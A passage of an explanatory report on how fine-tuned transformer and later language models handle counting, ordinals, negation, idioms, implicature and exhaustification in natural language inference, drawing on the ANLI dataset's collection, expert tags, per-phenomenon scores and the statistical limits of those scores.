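# Why transformer models fail on counting, ordinals, negation, idioms, implicature and exhaustification in natural language inference

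## The inference task and the six phenomena

In natural language inference (NLI), a person or computer program reads two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and picks one of three labels for how they relate. *Entailment* means that the hypothesis follows from the premise, *contradiction* means that the premise rules it out, and *neutral* means that the premise leaves it open. The task grew out of the Recognizing Textual Entailment competitions, which began in 2005. Entrants at first only had to say whether the premise entailed the hypothesis. The organisers introduced the three labels in 2008 (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, 2026), and the large datasets of the following decade kept them.

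The task has practical uses. A program that answers questions, for example, ought to be able to tell from "John bought a novel yesterday" that John bought a book. For some years researchers also treated the score as a rough gauge of how well a system understands language, because doing well on every kind of pair would require a grasp of word meaning, grammar, quantities, negation and a good deal of common knowledge.

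*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) illustrates all three labels with one photo caption, "Two dogs are running through a field". The paid writers saw this caption without the photo, along with some sample answers. "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment, because dogs are animals and a field is outdoors. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, because the dogs may be puppies and there may be a stick, but the caption doesn't establish either. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction, because the dogs cannot run and sit at the same time.

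The contradiction depends on the assumption that both sentences describe the same photo. Without it, there could be two dogs in a field and two other pets on a couch somewhere else. Bowman and colleagues discuss a pair in which one sentence reports a boat sinking in the Pacific and the other a boat sinking in the Atlantic. The pair is a contradiction if both sentences describe the same boat and neutral if they describe different boats. The researchers wanted each pair to have a single correct label, so they had writers describe one scene throughout.

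### What a person would infer

Under the usual definition in this field, as reproduced in NIST's *7th TEXTUAL ENTAILMENT CHALLENGE @ TAC 2011* (2011), a text entails a hypothesis if someone who reads the text would typically conclude that the hypothesis is "most likely true". The reader may use background knowledge, but the hypothesis must not follow from that knowledge alone.

Logicians use a stricter definition, in which one statement entails another if there is no possible situation where the first is true and the second false. Korman, Mack and colleagues compare the two ideas in *Defining Textual Entailment* and find that each allows inferences the other excludes. Anyone who reads "There are Algerians in Paris" will infer that there are Algerians in France, but the strict entailment fails because Paris could have belonged to another country. Anyone who reads that most of the passengers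 in a crash survived will infer that some died, although "most survived" would still be true if everyone had. Conversely, a premise that contradicts itself strictly entails every sentence, and a set of axioms strictly entails theorems that no ordinary reader would infer from them.

NLI therefore mixes several relations under one label. Arkoudas and Batzoglou separate them. "Tom is tall and thin" entails "Tom is tall" by its form alone, whatever the adjectives mean. "Tom is thin" entails "Tom is not overweight" only because of what the words mean. "Some students managed to pass the exam" suggests that some did not pass, but does not guarantee it. Because the labels come from people's judgements about all of these, Arkoudas and Batzoglou call the result "entailment by democracy". They point out that people make systematic mistakes in reasoning, and that a model could score well by copying those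 mistakes. The linguist and computer scientist Christopher Manning had defended the practice in 2006. He wanted careful, reasonably informed people to judge the pairs, and specifically not semanticists.

The wording of the instruction also matters, and it has changed. The competitions used "most likely true", while the writers of the later datasets had to use their knowledge of the world to produce sentences that were "definitely" true or "definitely" false given the premise. The crash survivors example is a clear entailment under the first wording, but a careful annotator could well label it neutral under the second. Such disputes affect implicature most.

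Three datasets come up again and again:

- SNLI, the Stanford corpus of Bowman and colleagues, has 570,152 pairs that start from photo captions.
- MultiNLI (often MNLI) has about 433,000 pairs in ten genres of written and spoken English, from fiction to telephone calls. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, built it partly because matters such as time, belief and possibility were so rare in SNLI's captions that they hardly affected the score.
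- ANLI, or Adversarial NLI, contains pairs that people wrote to fool a given model; Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, introduced it.

Each test pair has a gold label, which is the label treated as correct. In SNLI and MultiNLI, it is the label that at least three of five annotators chose.

### How a model gives a label

Most of the older results concern fine-tuned encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa. These are transformers, neural networks that represent each word of a text as a list of numbers and adjust that list based on the surrounding words. Developers first pretrain the network on a large amount of ordinary text, mainly by hiding words and training it to fill them in. They then fine-tune it by training it further on labelled NLI pairs. The network receives the premise and hypothesis as one sequence with a marker between them. A small final layer turns the network's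 internal numbers into a score for each of the three labels, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. The label with the highest probability is the model's answer. Fine-tuning adjusts the network's weights so that the gold label becomes more probable. The resulting model can only choose among the three labels and gives no reasons for its choice.

A present-day language model has no such layer. It produces text, so researchers have to put the task into words. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) ends its instruction by asking for one word, "entailment, neutral, or contradiction". For the models they ran themselves, the researchers took whichever of the three the model rated most probable as the next word. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) presents the labels as lettered options and compares the probabilities of the letters.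 The prompt in *Semantic Abstraction for Natural Language Inference* (2026) is a form with one field for the label and another for an explanation. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering.

How the question is asked affects a model's score. The models that Madaan and colleagues tested did poorly on most of the datasets when given only the question, and much better when also given one solved example. Language models can also be biased towards one answer whatever the pair. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 52% of the MultiNLI pairs, although each label is correct for roughly a third of them. They corrected for this by subtracting each answer's average score over all pairs from its score on each pair. Without some such correction, a model's bias towards one answer can be mistaken for a failure of inference.

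### The six phenomena

Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, tagged 3,200 ANLI pairs by hand with the kinds of reasoning each requires. They tagged a pair for negation, for example, only if a person needs the negation to reach the gold label; containing the word "not" was insufficient. Their scheme covers all six phenomena, though implicature shares a tag with something else.

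**Counting** is working out a number that the premise does not state. According to one ANLI premise, Mark Leiter and Jonathan Spector founded the Demand Institute in 2012. The hypothesis is "The Demand Institute was founded by two men". The gold label is entailment, but the model the writer was trying to fool predicted neutral. To reach the correct label, a reader has to count the names and know that Mark and Jonathan are usually men's names.

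Counting differs from reading a stated number. In another pair, the premise describes the American football coach John Fox as 63 years old and the hypothesis puts him under 60. Recognizing this contradiction requires comparing two stated numbers, without counting anything. Williams and colleagues tag the two cases separately, as counting and as cardinals (plain numbers such as 56 or 952). A test made up of stated numbers therefore gives little information about counting.

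**Ordinals** are words that give a position in an order, such as "first", "fourth" or "72nd". One premise gives the dates of an English cricketer, John Barnard, as 1794 to 1878, so the hypothesis "John Barnard died before his fifth birthday" is a contradiction. Ordinals often have to be converted before they can be used. A second premise sets a novel in the 17th century, and the hypothesis sets it in the mid 1600s. The reader must know that the 17th century is the 1600s and notice that the premise doesn't support "mid". The gold label is neutral, but the model chose entailment.

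**Negation** denies some content, using "no", "not", "never", a prefix such as "un-" or other means, and it reverses the direction of entailment. *Local Textual Inference* (Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch, 2005) gives a clear example. "Bill murdered John" entails "Bill killed John", because murder is a kind of killing. When both sentences are negated, the premise "Bill didn't kill John" entails the hypothesis "Bill didn't murder John", while the reverse is neutral, since Bill might have killed John by accident. A program that has only learned that "murder" implies "kill" will get the negated pair wrong.

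An **idiom** is a fixed expression whose meaning does not follow from its individual words. In one ANLI example, the premise mentions the assassination of the Mexican journalist Roberto Javier Mora García, and the hypothesis is that another individual "laid waste to" him. The gold label is entailment, but the model answered neutral. The hypothesis writer guessed that the model had not recognised the phrase.

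**Implicature** is what a writer suggests without asserting it. The most relevant kind here is scalar implicature, where using a weaker word suggests that a stronger one does not apply. From the premise "Some soldiers were killed", readers usually infer the hypothesis "Not all soldiers were killed", because they assume that a cooperative writer who knew all of them were dead would have written "all". The inference can be withdrawn. Zaenen and colleagues note that the writer could, without contradiction, go on to express a fear that all of them are dead. So the pair is an entailment if the question is what a person would infer, and neutral if the question is what strictly follows.

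Implicature is easily confused with **presupposition**, a background claim that a writer commits to by using a particular word or construction. "Kerry realized that Bush was right" and "Kerry didn't realize that Bush was right" both commit the writer to Bush having been right. Surviving negation in this way is the usual test for a presupposition. A writer who uses "some soldiers" can take back the implicature in the next sentence, but one who uses "realized" cannot comfortably add that Bush was wrong. Williams and colleagues put both under one tag, "pragmatic", so a model's result on that tag doesn't show which of the two it handles badly.

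**Exhaustification** means reading a statement as complete and taking the relevant alternatives it doesn't mention to be false. One ANLI premise describes a film of *The Sound and the Fury*, the novel by William Faulkner. The hypothesis is that "Two Chainz", an American rapper, wrote the novel, and the gold label is contradiction. The premise doesn't strictly exclude a second author, but readers assume that someone who names a book's author has named all its authors, so they conclude that the rapper didn't write it. The report later gives a formal account of this inference and discusses when readers make it.

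The phenomena overlap. In an invented example that Williams and colleagues use for counting, the premise mentions monasteries A and B and describes C as another of those on Mount Olympus, and the conclusion is that C is one of three. Counting the named monasteries gives three, but ruling out a fourth requires exhaustification. A number alone can raise the same difficulty. From the premise that Sue has four children, most people infer that she has no more than four. This is again an implicature, because a mother of five also has four. When a model gets a pair like this wrong, the error could lie in the arithmetic or in the unstated assumption.

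### Why a good overall score can hide a failure

Aggregate accuracy, the share of all test pairs that a model labels correctly, gives every pair the same weight. Suppose a test has 1,000 pairs, 20 of which need counting. A model that gets all 20 wrong and 930 of the others right scores 93%. An otherwise identical model that counts perfectly scores 95%, and a reader who sees only the two totals can't tell that counting made the difference.

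A model can also raise its total score without doing inference, because datasets contain annotation artefacts, which are regularities left by the people who wrote the hypotheses. For instance, writers who need a contradiction often use "not" or "never". Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained a simple word-based classifier on only the hypotheses in MultiNLI, and it labelled 54.3% of the test pairs correctly without access to the premises. A model can label many pairs correctly in this way and still fail wherever the premise matters.

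Nie and colleagues trained a RoBERTa model on SNLI and MultiNLI. It scored 92.6% on SNLI and about 91% on MultiNLI, but only 31.1% on ANLI, slightly worse than guessing. Some of that drop is expected, because the ANLI test pairs had already fooled models of the same general type. Even so, ordinary paid workers found those pairs with a few attempts each.

Most early results on the six phenomena come from fine-tuned encoders of 2018 to 2022 and may not hold for later models. In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis measured 56.1% on ANLI for a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on ANLI and other datasets, 75.2% for the language model Qwen3.8-27B without such fine-tuning, and 77.9% for the reasoning model Grok 4.7 on a smaller sample. These are overall scores that don't separate the phenomena. Developers have published little that would help separate them, since Madaan and colleagues found in 2024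 that GPT-3 was the only major language model whose developers had reported an NLI result at release. The evidence on current models comes mostly from separate studies of single phenomena, which later sections compare with the older findings.

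## Expert labels on examples that fooled models

The tags for the six phenomena come from a study of ANLI. Paid workers wrote ANLI's hypotheses while a model labelled them, and a pair entered the development and test sets only if the model got it wrong. The scores for each phenomenon are hard to interpret without knowing how the pairs were collected. If a large share of the pairs depend on negation, negation may have fooled the model, or it may only have been common in the source texts.

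### How workers and models produced ANLI

Nie and colleagues recruited workers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Each pair went through the same steps:

1. A worker received a premise (ANLI calls it the context) and one of the three labels, and wrote a hypothesis to fit that label. The instructions described entailment as "definitely correct", contradiction as "definitely incorrect" and neutral as neither.
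2. The target model labelled the pair, and the worker saw the probability it gave to each label.
3. If the model chose the requested label, the worker wrote another hypothesis for the same premise, with up to five tries in round one and ten in later rounds. If the model chose a different label, the worker wrote down why it might have gone wrong.
4. Two other workers checked the label. If only one of them agreed with the writer, a third broke the tie.

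In round one, for example, a worker was given a passage describing the German industrialist Eduard Schulte as "one of the first" to warn the Allies of the Holocaust, and was assigned the label contradiction. The worker wrote that Schulte was the only person to warn them. The target model predicted neutral, while both checkers chose contradiction. The pair went into the development set, which researchers keep out of training and use for analysis.

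Another passage described the Indian politician Kota Ramakrishna Karanth as the elder brother of a novelist. The worker, asked for a neutral statement, wrote that Karanth had a brother who was "a novelist and a politician". The model and one of the first two checkers labeled it entailment, but the third checker chose neutral.

In round one, the model disagreed with the writer on 29.7% of pairs, but the checkers confirmed the writer's label on only 18.3% of all pairs. In round two, they confirmed about half of the apparent errors. If two checkers agreed on a label other than the writer's, Nie and colleagues changed the label and used the pair only for training. They discarded pairs on which nobody agreed. The training set also contains many pairs that the model labelled correctly, so it is easier than the development and test sets, which consist entirely of confirmed errors.

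Workers earned a bonus for each hypothesis that fooled the model and passed the check, which gave them a reason to find a weakness and keep using it.

After each round, the researchers trained a stronger target model on the new pairs and started again:

- **Round one (A1)** used BERT-Large, fine-tuned on SNLI and MultiNLI. The premises were Wikipedia passages of 250 to 600 characters.
- **Round two (A2)** used RoBERTa, fine-tuned on the same data plus the round one pairs and FEVER, a fact-checking dataset that pairs claims with evidence. The researchers trained several copies from different random starting points and picked one at random for each attempt, so that workers could not exploit the quirks of a single copy. The premises were new Wikipedia passages.
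- **Round three (A3)** added the round two pairs to RoBERTa's training data. It also changed the texts. Besides Wikipedia, the premises came from news, children's books and short stories, transcripts of court cases and presidential debates, how-to articles from WikiHow, and the longer passages of an earlier entailment competition.

The workers' job became harder, from an average of 3.4 tries per confirmed error in round one to 6.4 in round two. The share of pairs that were confirmed errors fell from 18.3% to 8.1%, then rose slightly to 8.6% in round three. In the Wikipedia part of round three, the share was 6.9%, and workers needed an average of 7.4 tries per confirmed error. The final dataset has 162,865 training pairs, 3,200 development pairs and 3,200 test pairs.

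Nie and colleagues used several copies of RoBERTa in round two. When they later tested these copies on that round's pairs, the copies scored 19.3%, far below the 33% expected from random guessing. The workers had evidently found weaknesses that the copies shared.

### What the expert tagged

Nie and colleagues did the first analysis, sorting 500 development pairs from each round into broad types of inference. Williams and colleagues extended the analysis to all 3,200 development pairs in a 2020 preprint, and published a revised version with different models in 2022.

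To build the scheme, three researchers separately read pairs from round one, noted the kinds of inference they found and merged their lists. The result has 40 tags arranged in up to four levels. A pair that turns on a date, for instance, gets a tag for numbers, then for cardinals, then for dates. Five broad groups sit at the top:

- *Numerical* includes counting and ordinals.
- *Basic* includes negation and idioms, along with word meaning, comparisons and words like "and" and "or".
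- *Tricky* includes the pragmatic tag (implicature and presupposition) and exhaustification. It also covers changes of word order and wordplay, such as the false hypothesis "Raw is not an anagram of war".
- *Reference* covers who or what a name or pronoun refers to.
- *Reasoning* covers outside knowledge and judgements of what is likely.

A sixth group marks flaws such as spelling mistakes and doubtful gold labels. A pair can have several tags.

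One expert with ten years' training in linguistics tagged all the pairs, which took several hundred hours. A second expert tagged 300 of them again to check the first expert's judgement. The next section covers how well the two agreed.

The work took so long because Williams and colleagues tagged a phenomenon only if a person needs it to reach the gold label. A program can find every "not" or number, but it could not make that judgement.

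The Schulte pair contains dates that a reader doesn't need in order to label it. The premise gives his full dates of birth and death, so an automatic search would file the pair under numbers and dates. The label instead depends on the phrase "one of the first", which implies that other people also gave warnings and so Schulte was not the only one. The expert gave the pair an ordinal tag for "first" and a pragmatic tag for the inference that there were others, but no tag for dates.

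One pair from round two requires reasoning about negation. The premise says that Bernardo Provenzano "was suspected of having been the head" of a Mafia faction, the Corleonesi. The hypothesis is "It was never confirmed that Bernardo Provenzano was the leader of the Corleonesi". The gold label is entailment, but the model answered neutral. The premise contains no negative word, so the reader has to infer "never confirmed" from "suspected" by assuming that the writer would have mentioned any confirmation. The expert therefore tagged the pair both for negation and as pragmatic. A strict reader could defend the model's answer, since people can be suspected of something that is later confirmed.

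One exhaustification pair is less clear-cut. The premise says that linguistics involves the analysis of language form, language meaning and language in context. The hypothesis is "Form and meaning are the only aspects of language linguistics is concerned with", and the gold label is contradiction. Because the premise also lists context, the hypothesis is false even if the premise's list is incomplete. In the Two Chainz pair described earlier, however, the reader has to assume that the premise names every author. Williams and colleagues say they define exhaustification more broadly than linguists do, and their tag covers both kinds of pair. A model could handle one kind and fail on the other, and its score on the tag would not show which.

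Nie and colleagues counted how often various words occur in the same 3,200 pairs, so we can compare how often a phenomenon appears with how often it matters to the inference. In round one, 72% of premises contain a number, but only 41% of pairs require numerical inference. In round three, 22% of premises contain a negation, but only 15.8% of pairs require reasoning about negation. A test that selected pairs by searching for words would therefore include many in which the phenomenon makes no difference, and a model could do well on those pairs without understanding it.

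The rule involves judgement. In the preprint, the test was whether the phenomenon contributes to the label, but in the published version it is whether a person needs it to reach the label. Many pairs can be solved in more than one way, so careful experts can disagree about which steps a reader could have skipped.

### Scores on each phenomenon

Williams and colleagues scored eight models on the tagged pairs, including three target models from the collection. The other five were RoBERTa-Large, BART-Large, XLNet-Large, ELECTRA-Large and ALBERT-XXLarge, all transformers from 2019 and 2020 with 223 to 406 million parameters. They fine-tuned these five on SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER and the ANLI training pairs from all three rounds. The scores describe that generation of models. Current language models score higher on ANLI as a whole, and because the tags are public, anyone can repeat the breakdown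 for a newer model.

The measure is the correct-label probability, which is the probability a model assigns to the gold label. If the gold label is neutral and a model assigns 70% to entailment, 20% to neutral and 10% to contradiction, the pair contributes 0.20. A tag's score is the average over all pairs with that tag, and a model that spread its probability evenly would score 0.33. These models usually put most of their probability on one label, so the score tends to be close to the accuracy. The table gives the scores of three models over all three rounds, alongside each model's overall accuracy.

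| Phenomenon | Share of pairs | RoBERTa-Large | XLNet-Large | ALBERT-XXLarge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 2.3% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Ordinals | 5.1% | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Negation | 10.7% | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Idioms | 1.4% | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Pragmatic | 4.8% | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Exhaustification | 6.2% | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| *Accuracy on all pairs* | *100%* | *56%* | *58%* | *63%* |

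The pragmatic tag and exhaustification stand out because all five models scored 7 to 14 points below their overall accuracy on them. ALBERT, the best model overall, lost the most, and its advantage over the others nearly disappeared. Round two has only about 28 pragmatic pairs, and the five models scored between 0.26 and 0.40 on them, which is around chance.

Results for the other phenomena were less uniform. Accuracy on negation was 3 to 7 points below overall accuracy. On counting, four of the models scored 4 to 8 points below their overall accuracy, while ELECTRA showed no gap. Idiom accuracy varied most between models, from 0.42 for RoBERTa to 0.58 for ELECTRA, which matches ELECTRA's overall accuracy. However, the whole set has fewer than 50 idiom pairs, so a few pairs can change these figures substantially. Every model except XLNet scored higher on ordinals than it did overall.

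A model can also score low on the pragmatic tag because it followed strict logic. In a round three story from Nie and colleagues, a man called Greg fills in a survey and gives all the information he feels comfortable sharing. The hypothesis is "He gave some of the information he felt comfortable sharing". The gold label is contradiction, because "some" suggests "not all", and both checkers agreed. The model answered entailment, which is logically correct, since anyone who gives all of the information also gives some of it.

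Williams and colleagues also report the entropy of each model's predictions, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the labels. Entropy is 0 if one label gets all the probability and about 1.58 if all three get equal shares. XLNet's average on the exhaustification pairs was 0.12, roughly what results from putting 98 or 99% on a single label. Its average probability for the correct label on the same pairs was 0.48, so it nearly always put most of its probability on one label, and that label was wrong about half the time.

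One third is also a low baseline for these scores, because a model can beat it without seeing the premises. Nie and colleagues trained a RoBERTa model on all the data but showed it only the hypotheses. It scored 46.3% on the round two test pairs and 42.8% on round three, while the same model with premises scored 48.9% and 44.4%. Seeing the premises therefore added less than three points in each round. The researchers also checked whether poor training data explained the low scores. A model trained on ANLI alone reached about 86% on MultiNLI, so they concluded that the test pairs were too hard for the models of the time.

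The five models also tended to make the same predictions. Williams and colleagues found correlations of 0.54 to 0.65 between the outputs of any two models, but only 0.36 to 0.47 between each model's outputs and the gold labels. They took this as a sign that adjusting the usual pretraining and fine-tuning methods would not be enough to solve ANLI.

### Common and rare phenomena

A model may do badly on a phenomenon because it has seen few examples of it or because the phenomenon is hard to learn. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues called a tag common if it applied to roughly 10% or more of the development pairs, and rare otherwise. They had to assume similar proportions in the training pairs, which nobody had tagged.

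The models still struggled with four common tags: outside facts, what a pronoun or phrase refers to, changes of word order, and negation. Because the models had presumably seen many examples of these, the researchers concluded that the inferences need more complex knowledge. Of the six phenomena in this report, only negation is among the four.

Counting, idioms, the pragmatic tag and exhaustification are among the rare tags that models struggled with. The researchers did not rule out either explanation for these tags, and suggested adding more training examples to see whether the scores improved.

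The models' scores are some evidence that rarity isn't the whole explanation. Wordplay occurs in 4.5% of pairs and exhaustification in 6.2%, yet RoBERTa scored 0.62 on wordplay and 0.48 on exhaustification, and the other models also did better on wordplay. Outside facts matter in 24% of pairs, but no model scored above 0.56 on them. The comparison is imperfect because SNLI, MultiNLI and FEVER may contain these phenomena in different proportions. Still, within ANLI, how often a phenomenon occurs is a poor guide to how well the models handled it.

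### Where the text and the scores disagree

Some of the difficulty rankings in the published study do not match its figures, which matters because the rankings are easier to quote than the long tables behind them.

According to the appendix, counting is the hardest numerical type and ordinals are the next hardest. Counting does have the lowest numerical score for every model, though for ELECTRA it ties with numbers used as names. The claim about ordinals holds only for XLNet, which scored 0.54 on ordinals and 0.62 on cardinals. For each of the other four models, the two scores were within a point of each other. Inferences about people's ages were harder than ordinals for three of the five models.

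In these data there is almost no gap between models' performance on cardinals and ordinals. Williams and colleagues may still be right to suggest that models fail to carry their knowledge of "one, two, three" over to "first, second, third", perhaps because English does not form "first" from "one" or "second" from "two". The ordinal tag also covers Roman numerals, as in the hypothesis "George III comes after George II".

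All five models did better on wordplay than on exhaustification or the pragmatic tag, and three did better on it than on anything else in the Tricky group. The main text lists wordplay among the rare tags that models handle fairly well, but the appendix describes it as the hardest type in the group, with exhaustification close behind. That description may be left over from an earlier version. In the 2020 preprint, Williams and colleagues had tested nine other models, most of them smaller, and seven of those scored lowest on wordplay.

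Comparisons between whole groups are also unreliable. Tricky was the hardest group only for ALBERT, although the study describes it as the hardest for all models. The study describes Numerical and Basic as easier, but its main summary of scores seems to have three columns under the wrong headings, since the figures printed for Basic match the detailed scores for Reasoning, and the figures for Basic appear under Reference. In the detailed scores, Basic, which contains negation and idioms, was the hardest group for RoBERTa, BART and XLNet, though only by a point or two. Numerical was the easiest group for every model, but the other groups' scores are too close to rank.

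### How the mixture changed over the rounds

Each target model had trained on the pairs that fooled its predecessor, so changes in the mix of phenomena across rounds should reflect what the models learned. If training on round one taught a model to handle numbers, workers in round two should have had less success with numbers and turned to other phenomena. The shares for the six phenomena moved in different directions.

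| Phenomenon | Round one | Round two | Round three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 1.9% | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Ordinals | 6.2% | 6.7% | 2.8% |
| Negation | 5.6% | 9.8% | 15.8% |
| Idioms | 0.3% | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| Pragmatic | 4.7% | 2.8% | 6.7% |
| Exhaustification | 5.5% | 8.6% | 4.8% |

Numerical pairs made up 40.8% of round one, 38.5% of round two and 20.3% of round three. Williams and colleagues suggest that the small first drop may be due to an improved target model. The larger second drop coincides with the change of source texts. Wikipedia articles, unlike fiction, usually open with dates. Across the rounds, 39.7% of the Wikipedia pairs needed numerical inference, compared with 17.2% of the news pairs and 3.5% of the fiction pairs.

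Wikipedia supplied all 2,000 development pairs in the first two rounds and 200 of those in round three. If 39.7% of these 2,200 pairs are numerical, that makes about 873 pairs. The first two rounds account for 793 of them, which leaves about 80 for round three, or 40% of its Wikipedia pairs, the same share as in round one. By round three, the target model made fewer mistakes on Wikipedia pairs, but numbers accounted for as large a share of those mistakes as before. The overall share fell because of the new sources, so the fall is little evidence of whether training had cured a particular weakness with numbers. The fall in ordinals probably has the same cause.

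Negation's share rose from 5.6% to 9.8% between rounds one and two, although every premise still came from Wikipedia and only 2 or 3% of premises contained a negation. The workers were adding it themselves, and the share of hypotheses containing a negation rose from 6% to 10%. Once the model became harder to fool, workers may have found that negation helped against RoBERTa, though a different mix of workers could have had the same effect. In round three, the cause is harder to identify because the new texts contained far more negation than Wikipedia did.

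Nie and colleagues took the changes in their smaller sample as a sign that better models pushed workers towards more creative and harder kinds of inference. The rises in negation and idioms between the first two rounds are consistent with that, though the rise in idioms amounts to about 14 pairs. The new sources explain the changes in round three at least as well.

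## What a score for one phenomenon can and cannot show

The tags can be used to calculate how far any one phenomenon can move an overall score. The change in the total equals the phenomenon's share of the pairs multiplied by the change in the model's score on them. ALBERT, the best model that Williams and colleagues tested, labelled 63% of the 3,200 development pairs correctly. If it did as well on the 74 counting pairs as on the rest, then getting all 74 wrong instead would give it 47 fewer correct answers and lower its overall score by about 1.5 points. On the same assumption, getting all 45 idiom pairs wrong would lower the score by about 0.9 points. Even getting all of the roughly 342 negation pairs wrong would lower it by less than 7 points.

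A new version of the model that gained three points elsewhere would beat its predecessor while failing every counting pair.

### The price of small groups

Scoring each phenomenon separately exposes such failures, but the groups are small, and small groups give imprecise scores. Suppose a model would get a share *p* of all idiom pairs right, and a test contains *n* of them chosen at random. A pair counts as 1 if the model gets it right and 0 if not, so single results vary around *p* with variance *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging *n* independent results divides the variance by *n*. The square root of the result is the standard error, and about 95% of random samples give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the true one:

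margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The margin of error is widest when *p* is 0.5. For the 45 idiom pairs, it is then 1.96 × √(0.25 / 45) = 0.146, or about 15 points either way. It is 11 points for the 74 counting pairs, 8 for ordinals and for the pragmatic tag, 7 for exhaustification, 5 for negation, and less than 2 for all 3,200 pairs together.

The tag scores are average probabilities, not counts of right answers. Values between 0 and 1 with an average of *p* cannot have a variance above *p*(1 − *p*), so the formula gives an upper limit on the margin. For a model like XLNet, which puts almost all its probability on one label, the real margin is close to that limit.

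Several of the gaps in the previous section fall within these margins. Four models scored 4 to 8 points lower on counting than overall, but the margin for counting is 11. RoBERTa's 14-point deficit on idioms is just inside the margin of 15. ALBERT's deficits of 14 points on the pragmatic tag and 12 on exhaustification are well outside their margins. Splitting the data by round soon leaves too few pairs to measure reliably. Round one has only three idiom pairs, and four of the five models scored 0.66 or 0.67 on them, about the score for two right answers out of three.

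When two models are compared on the same pairs, only the pairs that exactly one of them gets right can separate them. On idioms, RoBERTa scored 0.42 and ELECTRA 0.58, or roughly 19 right answers against 26. If ELECTRA got everything RoBERTa got and seven more, chance would produce a split that uneven less than 2% of the time. If ELECTRA alone was right on 15 pairs and RoBERTa alone on 8, the difference would still be seven, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 21% of the time. The averages are the same in both cases, so a reader needs the models' answers to individual pairs to tell the cases apart.

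The number of comparisons also matters, because the scheme has 40 tags. If a model were equally good at all of them, testing each against the overall score at the usual 5% level would make about two look unusually hard or easy by chance. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false alarm would be 87%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 40 tests, this widens every margin by about two thirds, to 24 points for idioms. ALBERT's results on the pragmatic tag and exhaustification remain significant after this correction, but only just. The other four models had deficits on the same two tags, but this is weaker support than it seems, because all five models answered the same pairs and tended to make the same mistakes.

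### Whether two experts would tag the same pairs

These margins are calculated as if everyone agreed which pairs belong in each group. The second expert's tags test that assumption. The 2020 preprint by Williams and colleagues compares the two experts' tags on 200 pairs, and the published version compares them on 300. The samples probably overlap. These comparisons don't measure whether people agree on the inference label.

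Percentage agreement is misleading for rare tags, because two people who almost never use a tag will agree on nearly every pair by leaving it off. In the preprint, the experts agreed on 99% of pairs for the tag covering classical argument forms, such as "if A then B; A; therefore B", which is no more than chance would predict.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement *p*ₑ that two people would reach by chance if each used the tag as often as they actually did:

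κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On idioms, the experts in the preprint agreed on 97.5% of pairs, but kappa was only 0.27. This could occur if, out of 200 pairs, one expert tagged three as idioms, the other tagged four, and only one pair was on both lists. Chance agreement would then be (3/200 × 4/200) + (197/200 × 196/200), or 0.966, and kappa would be (0.975 − 0.966) / (1 − 0.966), or 0.27 when calculated from unrounded values.

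The published version doesn't report kappa, but it gives the percentage of agreement and the number of pairs each expert tagged. The last two columns of the table show the number of pairs both experts tagged and kappa, calculated from those figures.

| Tag | Kappa in the preprint (200 pairs) | Tagged by first / second expert (300 pairs) | Tagged by both | Kappa for the 300 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
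| Counting | 0.91 | 7 / 9 | 7 | 0.87 |
| Negation | 0.73 | 34 / 33 | 25 | 0.71 |
| Ordinals | 0.50 | 9 / 9 | 7 | 0.77 |
| Exhaustification | 0.47 | 22 / 14 | 10 | 0.53 |
| Idioms | 0.27 | 7 / 6 | 1 | 0.14 |
| Presupposition | 0.02 | 19 / 66 | 5 | 0.02 |

Counting and negation have high kappas, but kappa is imprecise for rare tags. The preprint's 0.91 for counting is based on about six pairs, and one more disagreement would have lowered it to about 0.8. The ordinal row leaves out ordinals used in dates, which had a separate tag and a kappa of −0.01 in the preprint.

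The experts tagged about the same number of pairs as containing idioms but chose almost entirely different ones, so the 45 idiom pairs used to score the models are largely one person's selection.

The "presupposition" row appears to be the pragmatic tag under another name, since the full list of tags has no separate presupposition tag. The second expert used the tag more than three times as often as the first, and only five pairs received it from both, about as many as chance would produce. The first expert's pragmatic pairs were hard for all five models, which is one of the clearest results in the study. It is much less certain that the pragmatic inference made them hard, because the second expert, who had five years of linguistic training, saw that inference mostly in other pairs.

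### What else differs between the groups

Even with perfect tagging, a group of pairs can be hard for reasons unrelated to its tag. The first expert gave each pair an average of 2.25 tags. The Demand Institute pair, for instance, requires knowledge of first names as well as counting. A model that can count to two could still fail it, which would lower its counting score.

A phenomenon's score also depends on where its pairs come from. ALBERT's average probability for the correct label was 0.64 on Wikipedia texts, 0.57 on fiction and 0.52 on passages from the older entailment competitions. Its accuracy was 76% in round one and 57% in each of the later rounds. More than half of the negation pairs come from round three and only about a sixth from round one, so a model with no particular weakness at negation would score below its average on them.

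Weighting ALBERT's accuracy in each round by the number of tagged pairs from that round adjusts for this. The result is the score to expect on a group if accuracy depended only on the round. For negation, that expected score is 60%, the same as ALBERT's actual score.

| Phenomenon | Pairs | 95% margin | ALBERT's score | Gap from overall accuracy | Gap after adjusting for round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
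| Counting | 74 | ±11 | 0.59 | −4 | −3 |
| Ordinals | 163 | ±8 | 0.65 | +2 | +1 |
| Negation | 342 | ±5 | 0.60 | −3 | 0 |
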